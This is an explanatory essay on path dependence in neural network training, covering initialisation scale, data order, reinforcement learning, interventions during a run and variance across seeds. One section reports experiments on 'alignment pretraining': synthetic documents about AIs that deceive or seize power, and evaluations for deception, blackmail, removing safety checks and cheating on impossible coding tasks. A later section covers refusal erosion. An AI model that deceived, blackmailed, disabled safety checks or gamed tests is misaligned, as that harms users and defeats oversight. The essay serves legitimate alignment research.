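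Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. A small spread can arise by chance, since the highest of 25 noisy averages always exceeds the lowest. With minibatches of 16, Adam's spread was 1.6 points, and its accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Even if the scale had no effect, 25 independent averages of ten such runs would cover a range of about 1.7 points, so the 1.6 points are not evidence of an effect. With minibatches of 128, the scale had a real but modest effect on Adam. Average accuracy dropped from 87.6% at a scale of 1 to 84.5% at a scale of 2.5, several times more than chance would explain.

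Das and colleagues explain the results by how much regularization builds up over a run. Regularization here means any pressure, deliberate or not, toward some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can erase the effect of the initial scale. Let its output be $abx$ and its loss $(abx - y)^2$. Only the product of the weights affects the output, so $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ give the same function as $a = b = 1$. The imbalance $D = a^2 - b^2$ is 3.75 in one case and 0 in the other. Write $g = 2x(abx - y)$. One step of gradient descent changes $a$ to $a - \eta g b$ and $b$ to $b - \eta g a$. Squaring both and subtracting, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, which leaves

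$$D_{t+1} = D_t\,(1 - \eta^2 g^2)$$

With a very low learning rate, training barely changes the imbalance. A higher learning rate shrinks it, but only while $g$ is nonzero, so a network that already fits every example keeps its remaining imbalance. Smaller minibatches also help shrink the imbalance because their gradients are noisier.

An explicit penalty on large weights, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$, works faster. It multiplies $D$ by about $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ at each step and keeps doing so after the network fits the data. Adam rescales the steps for $a$ and $b$ separately, so the terms proportional to $\eta$ no longer cancel. Das and colleagues therefore propose three running totals in place of the number of epochs, for plain SGD, for explicit penalties and for adaptive optimizers such as Adam:

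$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad \lambda \sum_k \eta_k, \qquad \sum_k \eta_k$$

In the first total, $b$ is the batch size. For plain SGD, training for ten times as many epochs multiplies the total by 10, and using a learning rate ten times as high multiplies it by 100. The table compares this total, calculated from the starting learning rate, with the spreads that Das and colleagues report for plain SGD without a penalty.

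| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Total for SGD | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls almost steadily as the total rises, and much of the fall comes after the total passes 1. Training for 5,000 epochs at the low learning rate changed very little. Those long runs used one seed at each of five scales, which is enough to establish a spread of over 20 points because results from different seeds differ by less than one point. The last row is harder to interpret because the networks reached only 91% accuracy on their training data at that learning rate.

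Results with explicit penalties fit the same account. With minibatches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, the spread was 17.4 points at a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$ and 0.9 points at $\lambda = 0.005$. But Das and colleagues offer the totals as an organizing principle, not a theorem about networks like these, and they tested only image classifiers on one dataset.

With a well-tuned SGD recipe (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a small weight penalty and augmentation) and minibatches of 128, the spread was 0.0 points, and test accuracy was 94.2%, the highest in the study. This comparison used only the initial scales 0.1 and 2.5, so it can't exclude a difference at scales between them. Even so, the effect of initial scale on test accuracy fell from 26.5 points to none when the rest of the training procedure changed, so a claim of path dependence has to name the procedure as well as the input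 varied and the outcome measured.

The starting point still matters under the tuned recipe. Jordan's networks also used SGD with momentum, augmentation and the same weight penalty, and changing one initial weight by 0.1% altered about one prediction in twenty. Under recipes like these, the scale of the initial weights can stop affecting average accuracy while their random draw still affects which pictures a network gets wrong.

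### The order of the data

Take two minibatches, A and B, with losses $L_A$ and $L_B$. At the starting weights $w_0$, let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of these losses. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. A step on A leads to $w_0 - \eta g_A$. At that point the gradient for B is no longer $g_B$ but approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. Two steps in each order therefore give

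$$w_{AB} \approx w_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

$$w_{BA} \approx w_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B$$

and the difference between them is

$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this for smooth losses and a small enough learning rate. The error term is at most a constant times $\eta^3$.

In a numerical example with one weight, the minibatch losses are $L_A = \tfrac12 w^2$ and $L_B = \tfrac12 (w-1)^2$, which have optima at 0 and 1 and a curvature of 1. The weight starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on A moves the weight to 0.45, and a step on B then moves it to 0.505. In the opposite order, the weight goes to 0.55 and then to 0.495. The formula gives $0.1^2 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.01$, which exactly equals the gap between the two final weights because the curvature is constant.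 The later minibatch has slightly more influence because its step starts further from its optimum, where its gradient is larger.

If training repeats the same order many times, it settles at 0.526 for A then B and at 0.474 for B then A. The gap is $\eta/(2-\eta)$, so if the learning rate gradually falls to zero, the gap closes and both orders end at 0.5. Under such a schedule, order has no lasting effect in a landscape with a single valley, but if there are several valleys, a small displacement may put two runs on opposite sides of a hill. That would fit Jordan's finding that changing only the first minibatch produced nearly the full disagreement between networks.

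Sweeney used the formula to predict which of two data sources a language model should train on first to reach the lower loss on a third. With one step on each source, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time when the model trained on worked answers to instructions. In 1,020 trials with a Llama model, it was right 81.5% of the time with 20 steps on each source and 65.3% with 50, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula is therefore a weak guide to the effect of order over a few hundred steps. Both orders used the same minibatches, and for language models, training changed only part of the final layer.

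Momentum can reverse the direction of the order effect. Suppose each step follows a running average of gradients that starts at zero, keeps 90% of its old value and adds 10% of the new gradient. In the example with one weight, A then B ends at 0.4956 and B then A at 0.5044. The earlier minibatch has more influence because its gradient contributes to both steps. If training continued, the later gradient's total contribution would approach that of the earlier one, so part of the effect is temporary.

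In the work on optimizer memory, Sweeney tested how the effects of data order grow with the learning rate by replaying data in different orders from one saved optimizer state. The variance between orders grew as the learning rate to the power 4.00 for plain SGD and 2.00 with momentum, as the theory predicts. For AdamW, the power was 1.83, close to the predicted 2.

Fresh shuffling largely cancels these displacements, but they can accumulate when every epoch uses the same order. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, tested this by training a small transformer on addition modulo 9,973, using 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs of numbers. When the order was the same in every epoch, test accuracy reached 99.5% after 487 epochs for one order and 659 for another. With a fresh shuffle each epoch, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs on the same pairs. Sorting the pairs by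 correct answer prevented learning altogether.

One of the two successful orders was a random shuffle, drawn once and then kept. LeDoux's main comparison is therefore between rules for ordering the data, which are settings like the scale of the initial weights, rather than between random draws under one rule. Even if changing the rule has a large effect, two fresh shuffles under the same rule may lead to similar results.

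The advantage of a fixed order also depends on how scarce the data are. In a smaller version of the task, with a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs available for training, fresh shuffling also worked, and fixed orders were only about 20% faster in a trial with one seed.

### Language models with separate seeds

PolyPythia is a public collection of small language models whose developers repeated pretraining with different seeds. Some runs of the 160-million-weight model differ only in initial weights, and others only in data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) compares three runs of each kind.

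Their outcome is the influence of each training text, defined by how much the text's gradient step brings the weights closer to where that run eventually ends:

$$\lVert w_T - w_t \rVert^2 - \lVert w_T - w_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

This expression gives the influence of a whole minibatch. Nishida and colleagues estimate this influence from saved checkpoints and divide it among the minibatch's texts. Literary texts had relatively more influence early in pretraining, and scientific and technical texts gained influence later. This pattern was highly consistent when only the initial weights varied, and it varied somewhat more when the data order changed.

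This is limited evidence that data order matters more than initial weights. It rests on three runs per condition, and Nishida and colleagues describe the difference without giving its size. They also measure the path the weights take and, as they point out, distance between weights doesn't directly measure how a model behaves.

A larger PolyPythia model, with 410 million weights, shows why separate seeds are useful. One outlier run had sudden jumps in the loss and poor final performance. Its initial weights and data order both differed from those of the other runs, so the comparison can't show whether either alone was responsible. Finding out would require training two more models, one with the outlier's initialization seed and an ordinary data-order seed, and the other with an ordinary initialization seed and the outlier's data-order seed.

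A pretraining run, unlike the training of Jordan's image classifiers, may stop before it has gone through its whole dataset. Changing the order then also changes which texts the model is trained on. To vary only the order, an experimenter has to select the texts first and then shuffle them.

### When a model generates its own training data

All these experiments used a dataset chosen before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model generates examples through its own actions, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. The examples at step 1,000 depend on the weights at that step, which depend on all the earlier examples, so an experimenter who changes the order of the data cannot expect its content to stay the same.

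A model that chooses between two actions shows the effect. Let it hold a score for each action, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and choose action 1 with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

A basic form of reinforcement learning moves the scores in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen action, in proportion to the reward $R$. If the model chooses action 1, $z_1$ rises by $\eta R(1-p)$ and $z_2$ falls by the same amount. If it chooses action 2, $z_2$ rises by $\eta R p$ and $z_1$ falls by the same amount.

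Suppose both actions always earn a reward of 1 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The model starts with equal scores, so $p$ is 0.50. If it happens to choose action 1, the difference between the scores becomes 0.5 and $p$ rises to 0.62. If it chooses action 1 again, the difference becomes 0.88 and $p$ rises to 0.71. A run that chose action 2 twice would have $p = 0.29$. The task favours neither action, and the average update is zero because larger steps are proportionally less likely. But individual runs move apart because choosing an action makes the model more likely to choose it again, as in the Pólya urn.

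With a constant learning rate, a run never settles on one action forever, but it can stay with one for a very long time. At $p = 0.999$, the model tries action 2 about once in 1,000 steps, and one try lowers $p$ only to 0.997.

The definition of path dependence needs a small change to cover this. In $F_T(a, r)$, the data order can be part of either $a$, the input under study, or $r$, everything else. Self-generated data can't be, because they are partly a result of training. The random numbers behind them can. Let $e_t$ be the random numbers that determine, at step $t$, which action the model picks and how its surroundings respond. Then

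$$D_t = G(w_t, e_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = U(w_t, D_t)$$

where $D_t$ is the new data, $G$ the process that generates it and $U$ the training update. An experimenter who holds $r$ fixed now holds the numbers $e_t$ fixed and lets the data differ.

That choice can change the result greatly. Suppose the model picks action 1 whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below $p$. Two runs start at $p = 0.50$ and $p = 0.60$, and both draw 0.55 twice. The first picks action 2 both times and ends at 0.29, while the second picks action 1 both times and ends at 0.75. The difference between them grows from 0.10 to 0.46 despite identical random numbers. If the experimenter instead makes both models learn from action 1 twice, they end at 0.71 and 0.75, and the difference shrinks to about 0.05.

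When two runs with different starting weights share the same random numbers, the difference between them measures the total effect of the starting weights, including any effect through the data each model generates. Replaying the same recorded actions to both models removes the effect through the data, but it also changes the training procedure, since a model may learn from actions it didn't choose. Claims about ordinary reinforcement learning therefore need evidence from runs in which the models generate their own data, though a replay can help show how much of the difference came through that data.

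Many reinforcement-learning methods subtract a baseline $b$, often an estimate of the average reward, from the reward $R$, so that the update depends on $R - b$. With a baseline of 1 in the example, $R - b$ is always zero, and $p$ stays at 0.50 whatever the model chooses. If the baseline is 0.8, the first choice of action 1 still raises $p$, but only to 0.52. If it is 2, the same choice lowers $p$ to 0.38, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it. None of these baselines changes the average update, but they do change how much individual runs differ from one another. A baseline estimated from past rewards may be wrong at first, so the earliest choices can still have an effect.

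Baselines also help when the rewards differ. Suppose action 1 has a reward of 1 and action 2 has a reward of 0.9. Without a baseline, a model that samples action 2 first raises the probability of that action from 0.50 to 0.61, even though it is worse. With a baseline of 0.95, sampling either action raises the probability of action 1 from 0.50 to 0.506, so the first sample no longer determines the direction of the update.

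The later data still depend on the model's choices, however good the baseline is. A run in which action 2 has a probability of 0.01 produces about one example of it in a hundred steps, while a run that stays at 0.50 produces about fifty. If action 2 is rewarded only after practice, the first run may never include enough attempts to reach that reward.

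## Deliberate changes: hyperparameters and interventions during a run

Developers also change training on purpose. They may raise the learning rate, penalize large weights, or feed the model a special set of documents for a while. If the finished model differs from one trained without the change, its history may be the reason, or the two runs may have been heading for different solutions.

### Settings that stay and changes that end

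In the one-weight model, the loss $(w^2-1)^2$ has valleys at 1 and −1. Suppose a developer adds a penalty of $0.5w^2$ for the whole run. Every run with a positive start then settles at $\sqrt{0.75}$, about 0.87, instead of 1. The penalty has moved the bottom of the valley, and a run that trained for a long time before receiving the penalty would also end at 0.87, so this isn't path dependence.

A permanent change to the learning rate doesn't move the valleys, but it can affect whether a run settles in them. Near $w = 1$, each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - 8\eta$, so runs settle there only if the learning rate is below 0.25. At 0.3, runs that start between 0 and 1 keep jumping back and forth across 1. This difference in results is also not caused by the run's history.

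A temporary change tests the effect of history more directly. If two runs use identical settings for the final part of training and still differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from something earlier in the runs.

A temporary change may also have no lasting effect, even if it is strong. With a penalty of $3w^2$, the one-weight model has a single valley at zero, and the weight shrinks toward it in every run. If the developer removes the penalty after 20 steps, the weight returns to the valley on its original side of zero, because the small steps never carried it across.

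Experiments on real networks have found both lasting and fading effects. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) tests two common forms of regularization, data augmentation and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). When either one was switched off after the first epochs, the networks generalized as well as if it had stayed on. Networks that had it only in the last phase, as they converged, generalized as badly as if they had never had it.

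Two comparisons in this experiment isolate the effect of training history. Networks regularized only early in training generalize better than networks that were never regularized, although both finish training with the same loss function. Networks regularized throughout training and networks regularized only late also finish with the same loss function, but they too differ in how well they generalize. If regularization worked only by moving the minimum of the loss, as the penalty does in the one-weight model, late regularization should have helped and the benefit of early regularization should have faded.

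*Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) reports that the effect of a different temporary change, extra noise in the gradients, fades. Small minibatches or a high learning rate make training noisier. The paper compares a network switched from high to low noise partway through training with one trained at low noise from the beginning. Soon after the switch, the first network's loss curve "snapped" to that of the second, and the two networks computed similar functions. The paper calls the low-noise route the "golden path".

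That result is for online learning, where every minibatch consists of new examples. In offline learning, which goes through one dataset repeatedly, the noise could also change the final function. Even online, the result doesn't extend to the weights in any simple way, since swapping two of a network's internal units can leave its function unchanged. The paper also acknowledges settings in which the golden path fails altogether.

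Nobody has yet established when it holds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that noisy and noise-free training learn the same features in the same order in a simplified network with no nonlinear parts, but leaves the general conditions open.

### Branching from a checkpoint

The experiment with the reset optimizer averages is one case of a general design that Sevetlidis and Pavlidis call branch-and-hold in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*. Two branches copied from a saved run differ in only one thing. They train on the same recorded minibatches for a window, then continue under the same settings to the final step. The experimenter compares them at the end of the window and again at the final step.

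The single change can be almost anything, including the order of the minibatches in the window. At the start of fine-tuning, one branch might keep the optimizer's averages from pretraining while another resets them.

The two comparisons separate effects that fade from effects that last. A difference present at the end of the window but gone by the final step has faded. The branches can also look alike at the end of the window and differ later, because the change left a difference that the first comparison missed. An experimenter who made only the first comparison would then wrongly conclude that the change had no effect.

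When the change is extra training data, the other branch needs extra data too. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of those particular documents with the effect of training for longer.

The branching point also matters. Kwok and colleagues found that even extremely small disturbances reliably made runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase, and that this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on. A disturbance with no lasting effect late in training might therefore have had a large one near the start.

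### Nudges and seeds

Commenters on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argued about a temporary change of this kind. One reader offered to bet against path dependence because results replicate so well, and a critic pointed out that applying an L1 penalty for about 100 steps had a lasting effect on a toy network. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push many weights to zero.

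The critic also expressed the argument in bits. An outcome with probability $p$ corresponds to $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a kind of model that arises from only one in $10^{15}$ random starts corresponds to about 50 bits. The critic thought a simple nudge could easily supply 50 bits. The two readers disagreed only about whether to call that path dependence.

Both can be right, as in the one-weight model when the initial weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. A negative start is then more than five standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, or about 22 bits of surprisal. If the model were trained with a thousand seeds, all the runs would almost certainly end at 1.

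If we subtract 0.6 from the weight just before the first step, a typical run starts at −0.1 instead of 0.5 and ends at −1. This change reverses the outcome for every run that would have started between 0 and 0.6, about 84% of them.

| Comparison | Chance that the two runs end in different valleys |
|---|---|
| Two runs with different random starts | about 6 in 10 million |
| A run and its copy, pushed by −0.6 before the first step | 84% |
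| The same, pushed after one step | 59% |
| The same, pushed after two steps | 32% |
| The same, pushed after five steps | about 1% |

(The learning rate is 0.05, as before.) Once a run has settled at 1, the push takes it to 0.4, and it climbs back.

The first row concerns one pairing and the other rows concern another, with the same outcome in both. The reader who offered the bet made a claim about different random starts, and evidence from replication supports it. The critic's claim was about interventions, and replication provides almost no evidence for or against it. The number of bits measures how rarely a random start produces an outcome, but it is a poor guide to how hard the outcome is to produce on purpose. In the one-weight model, a developer only has to choose whether to push left or right. With billions of weights, a push in a random direction would probably achieve little, so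 the developer would need a way to find a useful direction, such as training on well-chosen examples.

Hebbar and Hubinger's list includes both claims, with variance across seeds as property A and sensitivity to early interventions as property F. A definition that leaves out interventions is reasonable for judging whether one laboratory's run is a good guide to another's, but it is less useful for working out what an early intervention could achieve.

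The L1 example is weak evidence of how larger networks behave. It uses toy data, and a network that already fits its data has little gradient left to undo anything. Robert Kirk, another reader in the same thread, thought that some training processes are probably highly path dependent and others are not, so developers could choose which kind they want. Hubinger agreed.

### Documents about aligned and misaligned AIs

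Language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about AIs that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

One model trained on the ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

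The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered their scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the documents did not cover them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
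|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

These figures show that the training data affect behaviour, which isn't path dependence. The test for path dependence came next, when all the models went through the same post-training. This began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Both stages included some safety examples.

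After post-training, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also chose it less often than the ordinary-text model, although it had chosen it more often before post-training. These results are for scenarios that the documents covered, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They show that an effect on the base model doesn't reliably indicate even the direction of the effect on the post-trained model.

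Tice and colleagues also varied when the aligned documents appeared in training, and early exposure seems to have added little. When the documents appeared throughout base training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time without the special prompt. The rate was 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1% of base training, even though that model was trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text.

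Each condition had a single run, which took about 20,000 processor-hours. The published error bars show variation across eight phrasings of the questions, not across seeds, so the gap between 13.2% and 15.2% could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 34%, though these runs can't rule it out. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning, which developers of leading models use heavily.

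OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, adds that missing stage. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, or roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could mask or amplify the effect of the documents. The finished models had similar general abilities.

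On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained with aligned documents did best and the one trained with misaligned documents did worst, as expected, but the differences among the three models were smaller than in the original experiment. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are less closely related to the documents.

The researchers then gave the models seven evaluations in a chat format, including tests of deception, blackmail and removing safety checks. The model with aligned documents and the model with misaligned documents scored about the same on five of them. The model with aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, and the one with misaligned documents did better on a test of sustained concern for human well-being. The average scores of all three models did not differ significantly on tasks where the model acts as an agent,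 such as writing code for a problem that is impossible to pass without cheating.

OpenAI describes these as early negative results. The documents had a visible effect in situations like those they described, but the effect weakened as situations became less similar. Final scores can't show whether reinforcement learning erased a broader effect or whether the documents never had one. To find out, the researchers would need the same chat and agent scores from before the reasoning training.

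The answer also depends on which two models one compares. The models trained on either kind of document had chat scores at least as high as the model trained on neither, and on two evaluations the improvement was substantial. So training on documents about AI alignment may have had a lasting effect even where it made little difference whether the AIs in them behaved well. The researchers suggest that the documents made alignment failures more salient, which could have helped the model learn good behaviour later. But the model trained on neither kind received no other text in their place, so 340 million extra tokens on any subject might have had the same effect. Training a fourth model with 340 million tokens of unrelated text would distinguish between these explanations.

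Each condition had one run, as in the original experiment. A lack of significant differences among three runs is weak evidence that the true differences are small. The researchers also note that they tried only one kind of document and one point of insertion, and that 340 million tokens may have been too few. They did not control for the possibility that a model might score better because it recognizes that it is being tested.

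### Response to further training

All the comparisons so far cover only what a model does at a given moment. Two models can behave identically at that moment and still respond differently to further training. For example, the two-weight network with output $abx$ computes the same function with $a = b = 1$ as with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, so no test of its behaviour can tell the two versions apart. But one training step toward a new target, an output of 2 for an input of 1, with a learning rate of 0.01, raises the balanced version's output from 1 to 1.040 and the unbalanced version's from 1 to 1.085.

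Response to further training is therefore an outcome in its own right. To measure it, an experimenter gives every model the same additional training and compares how much each one changes. Let $R(w)$ be the percentage of harmful requests that a model with weights $w$ refuses, and let $P(w)$ be the weights after the additional training. The loss of refusal, which Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, call erosion, is

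$$E(w) = R(w) - R(P(w))$$

One experiment tested whether the last text in pretraining affects how a model responds to post-training. The researchers took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion weights, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained six copies of it, each on 500 million tokens from a different source: web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic textbooks. The safety text contained harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for helpfulness.

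After fine-tuning, the copy with web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy with safety text refused 88.2%. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the first copy and 24.0 points in the second. The table shows the points lost on three sets of harmful requests. It includes a copy with no extra pretraining and two trained on both the safety text and the differently filtered web text, in opposite orders.

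| Last text before fine-tuning | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

The first row shows why an experiment like this needs a comparison with substitute text. The safety text appears to preserve 13.8 points of refusal compared with no extra training, but ordinary web text preserves 5.6 of those points.

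The last two rows test order directly. Both copies were trained on the same billion tokens, and the copy whose training ended with the safety text lost 15 points less. This is path dependence even in Page's strict sense, which requires the order of events to matter. The effect of the safety text lasted through fine-tuning and DPO, but no protection remained after 500 million tokens of further pretraining on web text, so the experiment is no evidence that interventions early in pretraining last.

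The pattern also appeared outside DPO, when Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety copies by reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1. This training neither rewarded nor punished refusal, so the loss was a side effect. On a second arithmetic task, the copies lost 18.2 and 10.5 points.

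The safety copy kept its refusals even though DPO changed its weights. In a check with one seed, DPO moved the weights of both copies by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer. Lu and colleagues looked for an internal explanation and did not find one.

Their claim that the copies matched before DPO needs some qualification. They base it partly on tests that found no significant difference between the safety copy and any other, but with three seeds such tests can easily miss a difference. Their test across all six copies gives an F statistic of 3.3, which is significant at the 5% level because the threshold for six groups of three is about 3.1. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used as one of the measures of ability, was unlikely to show a difference, because the copies scored about 25%, the same as guessing. However, the safety copy started lower than the web copy in refusal, though within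 about a point, so a head start can't explain why it finished higher.

The three seeds varied only fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation. Each stretch of extra pretraining ran once, so the reported margins of error don't include variation between pretraining runs. Two further experiments make it unlikely that the result was due to chance. A separate copy trained on the safety text for only one pass, instead of 2.3, kept most of the protection. In Pythia-1B, a model from another family, the losses were 25.3 points after training on web text and 10.5 after training on safety text.

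It is less clear that the safety content itself provided the protection. Mathematics, filtered web text and writing about norms gave no consistent protection, which suggests the subject matters. But the copy with synthetic textbooks ended with a refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety copy's, and nobody has explained why.

The protection was also crude. The safety copy refused harmless requests more often, and a classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. Tests of flattery and of broader values showed no stable difference between copies.

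The extra text had less effect when it was a smaller share of the model's training. The same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion (too variable to distinguish from zero), and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of extra text relative to prior training, which fell from about 1% to about 0.01%. At the 49-billion checkpoint, 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none. The later checkpoints had also trained for longer, which may itself make a model harder to change.

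If the effect depends on the relative amount, the finding could matter for full-scale training. Olmo 3's midtraining phase was about 1.8% of the pretraining before it, a larger share than the safety text had in Lu and colleagues' main experiment. No one has run the comparison on a model the size of Olmo 3.

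## Differences in loss and in predictions on familiar inputs

Developers who train the same network with several seeds usually compare the finished models' loss or accuracy first. These scores average over many inputs, so two models can have the same score and still make different predictions on individual inputs.

### Lucky seeds

A network's accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of its accuracy in general. Let $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ be the share of a test set $S$ that network $h$ gets wrong, and let $\mathrm{err}(h)$ be the probability that it gets wrong a new example from the same source. Across networks trained with different seeds, the test-set variance is $\mathrm{Var}_h[\mathrm{err}_S(h)]$ and the distribution variance is $\mathrm{Var}_h[\mathrm{err}(h)]$. Only the distribution variance shows whether some runs produce better networks than others.

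Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To test whether the higher-scoring seeds were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

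The explanation is that errors on different pictures are almost independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If those successes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get picture $i$ wrong. With independent errors, the variance on a test set of $n$ pictures would be

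$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured figure was 0.149. Jordan proves that subtracting the predicted variance from the measured variance and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the distribution variance. The resulting standard deviation is only 0.033 points. Seeds therefore affect which pictures a network gets wrong, but they have very little effect on its error rate over the whole distribution.

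This result depends on how the networks were trained. After only 4 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on the underlying distribution, so some of those networks really were better than others. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model, 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose fine-tuning is unstable. Training several copies and keeping the best one therefore makes sense for the larger model but gains little for the smaller.

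For language models, the usual score is the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that this average has a standard deviation of 0.008 across seeds for models with 300 million weights. A difference of that size means one model typically gives the correct token about 0.8% more probability, such as 0.504 instead of 0.500. This standard deviation comes from five runs, so it could easily be wrong by a third.

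Small differences like this still matter when researchers compare training methods. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) repeatedly trained a model with 124 million weights. The loss curves of two runs differed by 0.011 on average when only the initial weights changed, and by 0.016 when only the data order changed. Studies of optimizers often treat a difference of about 0.01 as meaningful, which is no larger than the differences between these runs.

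Benchmark scores vary more. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that random initialization and data shuffling can change the benchmark accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion weights by 2 to 4 points. Some of this may be test-set variance. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points even if all the models were equally good.

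### Equal accuracy and disagreement

The disagreement rate of two classifiers is the probability that they give different answers to the same input:

$$D(h_1, h_2) = P_x\big[h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)\big]$$

If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; D(h_1, h_2) \;\le\; e_1 + e_2$$

Two classifiers can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If each is 95% accurate, they can disagree on 0% to 10% of inputs, depending on which inputs each one gets wrong.

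| Errors of the two classifiers | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| The same five pictures, with the same wrong answers | 0% |
| The same five pictures, with different wrong answers | 5% |
| Five pictures each, with none in common | 10% |

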